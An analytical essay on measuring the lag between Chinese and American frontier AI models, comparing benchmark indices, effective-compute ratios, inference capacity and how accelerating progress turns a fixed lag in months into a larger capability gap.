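The company Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of test scores, without item response theory. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version from late 2026 with nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for a quarter of the index, and the company sets the weight of each test by hand. A model that gains 10 percentage points on a test with a weight of 15 percent gains 1.5 points on the index, whether its test score rose from 50 to 60 or from 89 to 99.

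One of the nine tests, a set of long office projects called AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating. To include it in the average, Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 counts as 25 percent. The numbers 500 and 2,000 are conventions, but they determine how much an Elo lead adds to the index. A lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 index points.

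On an earlier version of this index, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the American frontier, compared with about five months on the ECI. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 57, three points below Claude Fable 5 but above Claude Opus 4.8 (56) and GPT-5.5 (55). On the ECI, Kimi K3 scored below both of those models, with a preliminary 155.5 against more than 158 for each.

The difference between a lag of five months and one of one and a half months must come from the choice of tests and how much each one counts. The Artificial Analysis index has a ceiling of 100, which squeezes high scores together and can affect the gap in points and the shape of a fitted trend. But the ceiling can't explain the difference in lag, because a nearest-match lag depends only on the order of the models and their release dates, and stretching out the top of the finished index would leave that order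 unchanged.

According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 58 percent of the index's weight went to tests of short coding problems and of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Kimi K3 was unusually good at these. It came first on a test of automating office software and second on AA-Briefcase, behind Claude Fable 5. Its ECI score was based partly on FrontierMath, where it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

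The ceiling still distorts the distances between scores. In the analysis, using the logits of Artificial Analysis scores to convert them into ECI scores reduced the average error by 37 percent. Even then, the conversion put Kimi K3 almost 3 points above its calculated ECI score. If that difference is more than noise, it comes mostly from the model's particular mix of strengths.

The analysis treats the ECI as the better measure of general ability and the Artificial Analysis index as a guide to everyday usefulness. That seems right for a buyer who wants an office agent, but the ECI, like the index, depends on human choices. Whoever selects its benchmarks also influences their weights, though less visibly. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

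Scores on either index depend on the edition. When Artificial Analysis upgraded its grading models in August 2026, scores rose slightly even though the tested models had not changed. If the leader's and follower's scores come from different editions, the gap between them reflects changes to the index as well as the lead.

### Can one number describe uneven abilities?

One objection to all these scales is that a model can be ahead in one skill and behind in another, and a single score hides this. Kimi K3 is an example, and Ho and colleagues found others in their own data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, than its overall ability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

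Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. A single ability score accounted for 81 percent of the variation in models' scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71 percent on those with more than 25. Greg Burnham analyzed nearly the same data for Epoch AI to find the patterns that best explain all the scores together. The main pattern was general ability, and the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

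Better evidence comes from predicting something outside the index. The evaluation group METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Ho and colleagues used ability scores to predict the logarithm of the time horizon and accounted for 85 percent of its variation. The median was 62 percent among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to make the same prediction. Combining the benchmarks evidently captures something that most of them measure poorly on their own.

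Correlations between skills across several years of models are weaker evidence about two models released in the same month. Height correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age, but it predicts little about vocabulary among ten-year-olds. Likewise, almost every skill of language models improved between 2023 and 2025, which makes all the skills look closely related. When a leader and follower are only a few points apart, their different strengths can matter more than the difference in their general scores.

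A single number therefore works well for identifying a one-year lag between models, but less well for a two-month lag. Epoch AI now also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and computer security, on the same scale as its general index. A model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model that scores 160 overall.

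For some decisions, only one skill matters. In a test published by NIST (2026), the US standards institute that houses CAISI, Kimi K3 broke through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six and seven. Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error, but this comparison would still be more useful to someone worried about cyberattacks than Kimi K3's third place on a general index.

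### What rankings leave out

Rankings don't show the size of the gaps between models. In Stanford HAI's figures for March 2026, xAI was one place ahead of Google on the Arena with a lead of 1 point, which means voters would be expected to prefer its model about half the time. Mistral was also one place ahead of Meta, but its lead was 81 points, for an expected win rate of 61 percent. Anthropic, in first place, was three places ahead of OpenAI but led by only 22 points, for an expected win rate of 53 percent.

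A ranking also omits the uncertainty in the scores. In Epoch AI's table from mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was first with 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 was second with 161.0. Both scores had uncertainty intervals more than 10 points wide, so the table gives almost no evidence that GPT-5.5 Pro was the better model.

A follower's rank can also fall while its distance from the leader stays the same. If an American company releases two models that score slightly above the best Chinese one, the Chinese model drops two places, even if both new models score below the existing leader. Leaderboards that list one model several times, at different settings, have the same effect.

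Counting how many tests a model wins, like ranking models, ignores the margins. In the results Moonshot published for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A model could win 19 of 35 tests by one point each and lose the other 16 by twenty. The count also depends on which tests are included, and 24 of these 35 measured vision or work as an agent.

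Unlike score gaps, rankings stay the same however the scale is stretched or shifted. Rankings and release dates are enough to calculate a nearest-match lag or how long a model stayed in front. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Measuring how far ahead either model was during that time requires the scores.

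## Gaps in effective compute

Scores and release dates describe finished models. The third measure of a lead compares what developers put into them.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. When a developer publishes enough detail, Epoch AI estimates this number by multiplying the model's parameters by the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, and then by six. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

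*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that between 2012 and 2019, better methods cut the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, by 97.7 percent, or a factor of about 44.

Effective compute is the number of operations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, with efficiency set to 1 on some reference date. If methods become 2.8 times as efficient over the following year, a model trained at the end of that year with 10²⁵ operations has an effective compute of 2.8 × 10²⁵, which is the number of operations needed to match it with the old methods.

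### From a ratio to a number of months

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, and the leader now has R times as much as the follower. The leader had the follower's present amount τ years ago, and has since multiplied it by g^τ. So g^τ = R, and taking logarithms gives

τ = ln R / ln g.

The growth factor g is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly growth in efficiency. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses 2.8 for efficiency and 5 for the training compute of the largest models. The figure of 5 describes 2010 to 2022, and more recent estimates of the supply of AI chips show slower growth. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Luke Emberson) reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*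 (Josh You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag for a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (largest training runs, 2010–2022) | 14 | 10.5 months |
| 3.3 (all AI chips, since 2022) | 9.2 | 12.4 months |
| 2.5 (new AI chips, since 2024) | 7 | 14.2 months |

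At current growth rates, a tenfold gap in effective compute corresponds to a lag of 12 to 14 months. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to the same rate, and 14 months will be the better estimate. The total number of chips is only a proxy for the size of the largest training runs, because chips also run experiments and serve customers. The efficiency figure of 2.8 comes from 2024 research, and if methods have improved faster since then, all three lags would be shorter.

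These lags are backward-looking, because g is the leader's past growth. The forward-looking lag depends on the follower's growth. A follower that spends the same amount every year still benefits from better methods and from cheaper hardware, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.4-fold a year. Its effective compute grows 2.8 × 1.4 = 3.9-fold a year, so it will need 20 months to grow it tenfold.

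If ability rises by the same number of points each time effective compute grows tenfold, a ratio of effective compute also corresponds to a gap in points. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the ability scale of Ho and colleagues, on which the ECI is built, behaves roughly like this. The frontier gains about 14 ECI points a year, and a tenfold increase in effective compute takes 12 to 14 months, so that increase corresponds to about 14 to 17 points. By the same arithmetic, the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 corresponded to a 3- to 3.5-fold gap in effective compute.

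### Why more computation can buy a lower score

These are Epoch AI's estimates of raw training compute for eight models, with its own label for how reliable each one is:

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147.4 |
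| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 148.2 |

Grok 4 used 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower.

Ordinary progress in methods explains only part of how Kimi K2.5 came so close to GPT-5. By the conversion above, its 1.8-point deficit means GPT-5 had about 1.3 times as much effective compute. Since GPT-5 had 11 times as much raw compute, Moonshot's methods must have been between eight and nine times as efficient as OpenAI's. If methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, progress between the two releases accounts for a factor of 1.6, leaving a factor of about five unexplained.

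Moonshot may have found unusually efficient methods, or saved computation through distillation from stronger models. OpenAI may have spent some of its computation on abilities that the index doesn't test. The factor of five could also come from errors in the estimates. In one of its notes, Epoch AI uses "likely" to mean correct within a factor of ten either way, and "speculative" is a weaker label.

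Comparisons among open-weight models are more reliable because their developers publish more. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other and used almost the same amount of compute, yet they are 5 points apart. DeepSeek gained more than 4 points between May and December 2025 with only 5 percent more training compute. At the frontier's rate of progress, 4 or 5 points is a lag of about four months, almost none of which would appear in a comparison of raw compute.

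### Who gains from better methods

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of more efficient training. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a fixed budget buys a better model, which helps every developer, including the best-funded ones.

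In their main example, three developers have large, medium and small budgets, and nobody can yet build a model with some new ability. As efficiency rises, the developer with the large budget is the first to build one. Later the medium budget is enough, and then the small one. By that time the richest developer has moved on to abilities that the others can't afford.

At the growth rates used by Gundlach and colleagues, every developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year if spending stays constant. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget then reaches the leader's present level after 20 months, one with a hundredth after 40 months, and one with a thousandth after five years. The lags stay constant because the ratios between budgets do. In practice, the leaders have also been raising their budgets, which widens the ratios and lengthens the lags. Pilz and colleagues cite at least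 $4.6 million of computation for GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues accept that leaders will outspend followers, but predict that the gap in performance will close anyway. They measure performance by *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Lower is better. Their formula for the loss of a model with effective compute C is

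loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The 1.7 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because human writing is partly unpredictable. More compute can reduce only the loss above this floor, and ten times as much compute removes 30 percent of that excess. If the follower is 0.5 above the floor, a leader with ten times its compute is ahead by 0.15. Once better methods have brought the follower to 0.1 above the floor, the same tenfold ratio gives a lead of only 0.03.

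The gap eventually shrinks even if the ratio keeps growing. Suppose that two developers both start with $1,000 of computation, about 10²⁰ operations. One keeps its budget constant, while the other raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, which is the historical growth in training compute after allowing for cheaper hardware. The formula then gives:

| Years since the start | Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Time lag in years | Gap in loss |
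|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 4.8 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 9.6 | 0.01 |

The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then falls towards zero, while the time lag grows by almost half a year every year. After two decades the follower is nearly ten years behind, but those ten years of progress have barely improved the leader's predictions.

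Whether the follower has usefully caught up depends on how much small differences in loss matter. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they can matter a great deal. For example, a model has to learn the rules of elementary arithmetic to predict text that involves it, but very little text does, so learning them reduces the loss only slightly. A slight advantage may also decide a contest between two models.

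In the 2026 follow-up, Fogelson and colleagues work out when the gap closes. If a measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the follower converges on the leader in the long run, provided the follower's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. If the measure has no limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Time horizons and the ability scale behind the ECI grow faster than that, so the gap does not close on either measure.

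The gap between two models can shrink on one measure and persist on another. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps, and a model fails at each step with probability ε. The longest task it can complete half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If the leader has this 90-fold advantage and the follower's error rate is 1 percent, the leader's is 0.5 percent. Their success rates on a single step differ by half a percentage point, but the leader can complete tasks of 138 steps half the time, and the follower tasks of 69. If the follower's error rate falls to 0.1 percent and the leader keeps its 90-fold advantage, the success rates differ by only 0.05 percentage points, but the leader can still complete tasks twice as long.

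Pilz and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues differ mainly over how close the performance ceiling is and how much progress near it is worth. Pilz and colleagues treat ceilings as a special case. Their example is reading handwritten digits, which classifiers have done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and they agree that followers catch up on such tasks. Gundlach and colleagues treat diminishing returns as the general rule because they assume that all models learn from the same fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data the models generate. Developers now rely heavily on such training, which makes the assumption of a fixed body of text hard to defend.

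Both analyses assume that followers get the leaders' better methods, which may not hold if leaders keep those methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms for GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4. Fogelson and colleagues argue that leaders and followers will still eventually converge on measures with a limit if some progress is shared, though secrecy would delay this. Convergence could take a long time even without secrecy. Using an older estimate of how fast loss falls, Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap peaks after about ten years instead of three.

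Their evidence on past gaps is mixed. The best models within a fixed price range converged on the best models overall. When they limited models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow, though the data were sparse. This is a weak basis for predicting the next few years. A buyer with a fixed task can reasonably expect cheap models to become good enough for it, but that doesn't imply that the followers' best models will match the leaders' on harder work.

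### Computing power for running models

Developers also need chips to run a model after training. The number of copies that can run at once is the available computing power divided by the amount each copy uses. Two developers whose models score equally can therefore get very different amounts of work from them. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader could keep running more copies than its rivals even after a performance ceiling had erased its lead in quality.

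Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated how large the difference between two sites can be. They studied Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which is one of the largest in China. They used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much electrical power its AI buildings could supply to computers. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably fill those buildings, and estimated that about 113,000 are in operation.

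Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, so Cottier and Bye converted them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing speed. Huawei's Horinger data center has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. If both sites ran the same model equally efficiently, Colossus 2 could run 14 copies for every copy at Horinger. The 90 percent interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 for early 2028.

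A model that needs less computation per task can make up for a shortage of chips. If the model at Horinger needed a fourteenth as much computation per task as the one at Colossus 2 and did equally good work, the two sites would get the same amount done. H100-equivalents measure peak calculating speed but not memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a large language model.

At the national level, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing power at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and considers it more important than a research lead of a few months. More computing power means more AI researchers running experiments in parallel, and more AI workers in the economy or the military. The argument gets stronger as models can do more of this work unsupervised. It also depends on who controls the chips, and Parrack considers the objection that China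 might pool its computing power while the United States could not.

The falling cost of running models makes it easier for followers to use old capabilities. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 when a model first reaches some level costs about 18 cents by the time a follower with an eight-month lag gets there.

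Individual benchmarks can differ a lot from this average. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, the science test. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could do this for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the decline at roughly 725-fold, whereas a price falling 13-fold a year would have dropped less than 50-fold over the same period.

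Lower running costs don't by themselves help followers narrow the gap with leaders. Tabarrok argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because those companies' own models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. If costs fall equally for both sides, a developer with 14 times as many chips can still run 14 times as many copies.

### Why outsiders have to guess

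Epoch AI has no training compute estimate for most of the recent closed models on its index, because their developers don't publish enough to calculate one. Estimates are somewhat uncertain even when developers do publish details. For Llama 3-70B, estimating from the parameter and token counts gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, while estimating from Meta's reported chip-hours and the chips' likely speed gives 9.8 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI used a value in between.

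For closed models, the estimates can depend on press reports. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute from a reported cost of at most 20 million euros, an assumed rental price of 1.9 euros per chip-hour, and a guess that the chips ran at 30 percent of their top speed. Its 90 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a factor of more than five. Effective compute grows 9.2-fold a year, so that factor equals nine months of growth, which is as long as many of the leads people want to measure.

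It isn't always clear which compute to count, either. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI notes that Flash's total therefore implicitly includes the compute for Pro. Counting only the final training run would make Flash look far more efficient than it was.

Algorithmic efficiency is even harder to observe, since companies keep their best methods secret. Outsiders can infer it from a model's scores and training compute, as in the comparison of Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5, but any error in the compute estimate becomes an error in the efficiency estimate. An effective-compute gap calculated from scores, such as the factor of three derived from the 8-point gap, can't serve as independent evidence about those scores.

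Efficiency may vary with the scale of training. Fogelson and colleagues cite research showing that many improvements in methods help more as training runs get larger. A method might, for example, halve the computation needed for a small run but cut it by nine-tenths for a large one. The ratio of two developers' effective compute would then depend on the scale used for the comparison.

The total number of chips is also uncertain when the owner is secretive. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the number of chips in China from the amount of AI work done there. The minimum is about 558,000 H100-equivalents. The figure rises to 2.8 million if the whole fleet, including chips that are idle, in transit or not yet online, is busy 20 percent of the time. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million, so China's total could be between half and two and a half times the capacity of that one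 American site.

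## Why the same lag becomes a larger gap when progress speeds up

The faster the leader improves, the more capability a lag of a few months represents. If the leader speeds up while the follower stays seven months behind, the capability gap grows even though the lead measured in months is unchanged. The lag may itself change when the pace does, but assuming it stays constant makes the effect of speed easy to calculate.

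### Adding up the leader's recent progress

If the follower retraces the leader's path exactly τ months later, the gap on every date is L(t) − L(t − τ), the leader's progress over the last τ months. If r(s) is the leader's pace at date s, this is the integral

gap(t) = ∫ r(s) ds, from s = t − τ to s = t.

At a constant pace, the integral is r × τ on every date, so the gap stays the same. If the pace varies, each new month adds the leader's latest progress to the total and removes the progress it made τ months ago. The gap therefore changes at the rate

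r(t) − r(t − τ).

The second term is also the follower's current rate of progress, because the follower is now making the gains that the leader made τ months ago. The gap grows as long as the leader is progressing faster than it was τ months earlier.

Suppose a leader has been gaining 1 point a month, with a follower six months behind, and then doubles its pace:

| Months after the speed-up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
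|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 6 |
| 3 | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| 6 | 112 | 100 | 12 |
| 9 | 118 | 106 | 12 |

The gap takes six months to double. After that the follower also gains 2 points a month, so the gap stops growing but doesn't shrink. If the leader's pace instead kept rising by 0.1 points a month every month, the gap would grow by 0.6 points a month for as long as the acceleration lasted.

Only a lasting increase in pace makes the gap permanently larger. If a new method gives the leader a one-time jump of 5 points and the leader's pace then returns to normal, the gap is 5 points larger for six months, until the follower makes the same jump. A few months of data are often not enough to tell a jump from a lasting change of pace.

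### Seven months on the Epoch index

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lag by an average of seven months. That lag equals 3.5 points on the ECI if the leader gains 6 points a year and 8.2 points if it gains 14. Epoch AI reports both rates, which appear to be the frontier's pace before and after reasoning models arrived.

The two rates describe different kinds of model over overlapping periods. The 14-point rate comes from a line through 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The 6-point rate comes from ten non-reasoning models that each set a record for their kind, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Half of those ten came out after o1-mini, when non-reasoning models were no longer at the frontier. GPT-4.5 scored 5 points lower than o1, which came out two months earlier.

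The frontier was probably rising by less than 6 points a year before September 2024. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024, the best score rose by 3.8 points in 15 months, or about 3 points a year. At that pace, a seven-month lag is a gap of less than 2 points. This figure understates the earlier pace, because GPT-4 scored unusually high for its time. In Epoch's other fit, which includes earlier models, the frontier rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. By that estimate, the same lag now means a gap of nearly twice as many points.

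### Did the gap between American and Chinese models grow?

If the frontier has followed a straight line since September 2024, a fixed seven-month lag should have produced a constant gap from about April 2025 onward. This can be checked against the scores Epoch AI used for its trend, which date from 1 September 2026. The lags in this table come from interpolating between the record-setting American models that scored just below and just above the Chinese model. The last column divides the gap by the lag to give the leader's average pace over those months.

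| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Lag in months | Leader's pace (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2025 | o1 (142.7) | DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | 9.6 | 5.7 | 20 |
| 20 January 2025 | o1 (142.7) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 13 |
| 27 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 6.9 | 7.0 | 12 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | 10.7 | 6.1 | 21 |
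| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 5.2 | 4.9 | 13 |

The first two rows show the follower making a jump that the leader had made earlier. OpenAI's first reasoning models had raised the frontier by more than 6 points in one day in September 2024. The gap stayed wide until DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, when it shrank by two-thirds overnight. A comparison starting on 19 January 2025 would therefore show the gap narrowing over the following year, but one starting a day later would show it more than doubling.

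Averages over longer periods are less sensitive to the starting date. Across all days, the gap averaged 5.2 points from January to August 2025 and 8.2 points over the same months of 2026. A faster frontier is not the obvious reason for the increase, since both periods lie on the same 14-point trend. Between late January 2025 and late January 2026, the leader's pace hardly changed, but the lag grew from 2.7 months to 7. Even if R1's lag is measured as the full 4.3 months back to o1-preview, China was further behind in time a year later.

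The growth of the gap between January and April 2026 fits the formula better. The lag fell by almost a month, yet the gap grew by nearly 4 points, because American companies had released several much stronger models in quick succession. The leader improved at a rate of 21 points a year during the lag, compared with 12 in January. By July the rate had fallen to 13 and the lag was shorter, so the gap halved.

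Some of this variation is noise. The 90 percent interval is about 3 points wide for Kimi K2.6 and about 6 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so an error in either score could change the calculated pace considerably. The straight trend is also an average over almost two years, and a lag of five or six months can fall in an unusually fast or slow part of that period.

### Ratios and differences

Whether a gap has grown can also depend on the scale. METR's time horizons are lengths of task, measured in hours of human work, and they have grown exponentially. With a doubling time of D months, a lag of τ months makes the leader's horizon

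2^(τ/D)

times as long as the follower's. For an eight-month lag, the ratio is about 2.2 if horizons double every seven months and 4 if they double every four.

METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months for models since 2019. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that a later update put the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold before. Halving the doubling time squares the ratio between the leader's and follower's horizons, so an eight-month lag now corresponds to a ratio of 4.9, up from 2.2.

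METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A model eight months behind GPT-5 would have a horizon of 62 minutes at the old rate of progress and 28 minutes at the new rate.

The difference in hours grows even if the doubling time stays constant. Suppose horizons double every four months and the follower is eight months behind. When the leader's horizon is 4 hours, the follower's is 1 hour, so they are 3 hours apart. A year later both horizons are eight times as long, at 32 hours and 8 hours, and the difference is 24 hours. The leader's horizon is still four times the follower's, and that ratio would rise only if the doubling time shortened or the lag grew.

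If the lag stays the same, steady progress widens the gap between time horizons in hours, but only faster progress widens their ratio. The gap in ECI points behaves more like the ratio because ECI scores track the logarithm of the time horizon. A constant gap in points therefore corresponds roughly to a constant ratio of horizons and a growing difference in hours.

Rescaling a measure of capability can turn any rising curve into a straight line, or make a straight line curve upward, which is a problem for any general claim that AI progress is accelerating. Rescaling also changes the capability gap, though not the lag in months, so a claim that the gap has grown needs a scale that is meaningful in itself. Examples include the hours of work a company can hand to a model and the odds of solving a task.

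The curve also affects how the ratio for a fixed lag will change. On a hyperbolic curve, which rises faster than any exponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the ratio keeps growing. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola or a straight line. The shorter doubling time since then suggests a switch to a faster exponential, which would raise the ratio once and then leave it constant.

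This is difficult to test on the newest models. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In the example above, it could have reliably measured the follower's horizon of 8 hours but not the leader's of 32. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the abilities most relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If a test can't register the leader's latest progress, the measured gap will shrink even though the real one is growing.

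### Evidence of a faster pace

Progress on both the ECI and time horizons appears to have sped up by a factor of about two in 2024. Epoch AI's April 2026 report *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. It could not isolate one cause, because developers made several changes within a few months. They used more computing power to answer each question, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and built models that write out their reasoning.

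One of the four measures in that report, based on a newer version of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A single straight line fitted it best, so a given lag on WeirdML produces the same size of gap now as it did before reasoning models. Epoch AI suggests that the test may differ from what developers have recently trained for, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If so, the speed-up partly reflects which skills developers concentrate on, and the ECI and time horizons would not be fully independent evidence for it, because both depend heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, which are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning.

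The pace may have increased again in late 2025, but this is less certain. METR examined internal data, including scores of unreleased models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning.

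The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, estimates that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI are now rising by 29 points a year. At that pace, a seven-month lag would be a gap of 17 points. But dprkay also found that the data fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic built its Mythos models, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. The gap at a fixed lag would then widen during the jump and eventually settle at 1.63 times its former size. Mowshowitz accepts that the released models' scores alone could be read as a jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

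*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, raises a different objection. On this account, the frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI did, and OpenAI then pulled ahead. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024 but roughly doubled their pace in late 2025. Each company sped up once, perhaps for the same reason, and the frontier has not become four times as fast as before 2024.

The formula for converting a lag into a gap uses the frontier's pace, not one company's. When Anthropic doubled its speed, it was partly catching up with a frontier that OpenAI had already made faster. nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic is now moving faster than OpenAI. If so, Anthropic's lead would somewhat increase the frontier's pace and the gap that a month's lag represents, but by less than a factor of two.

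### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

The largest reported acceleration is in pretraining loss, a model's loss before reinforcement learning and other later training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training.

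In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these figures. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

For a follower eight months behind OpenAI, the gap in loss would have been about 0.015 before the break. It would have started to widen in February and reached 0.059 four months later, when four months of the lag fell before the break and four after it. After eight months it would have settled at 0.104, seven times its old size, although the follower would still have been eight months behind.

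That does not make the follower seven times as far behind in ability. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 nevertheless scores 27 points higher on the ECI. A follower nearly three years behind would have seemed almost level if judged by pretraining loss alone.

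The progress that pretraining loss doesn't capture came from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of that difference. The slow decline in loss before 2026 is therefore a poor baseline for overall progress, because OpenAI was improving its models mainly by other means during that period.

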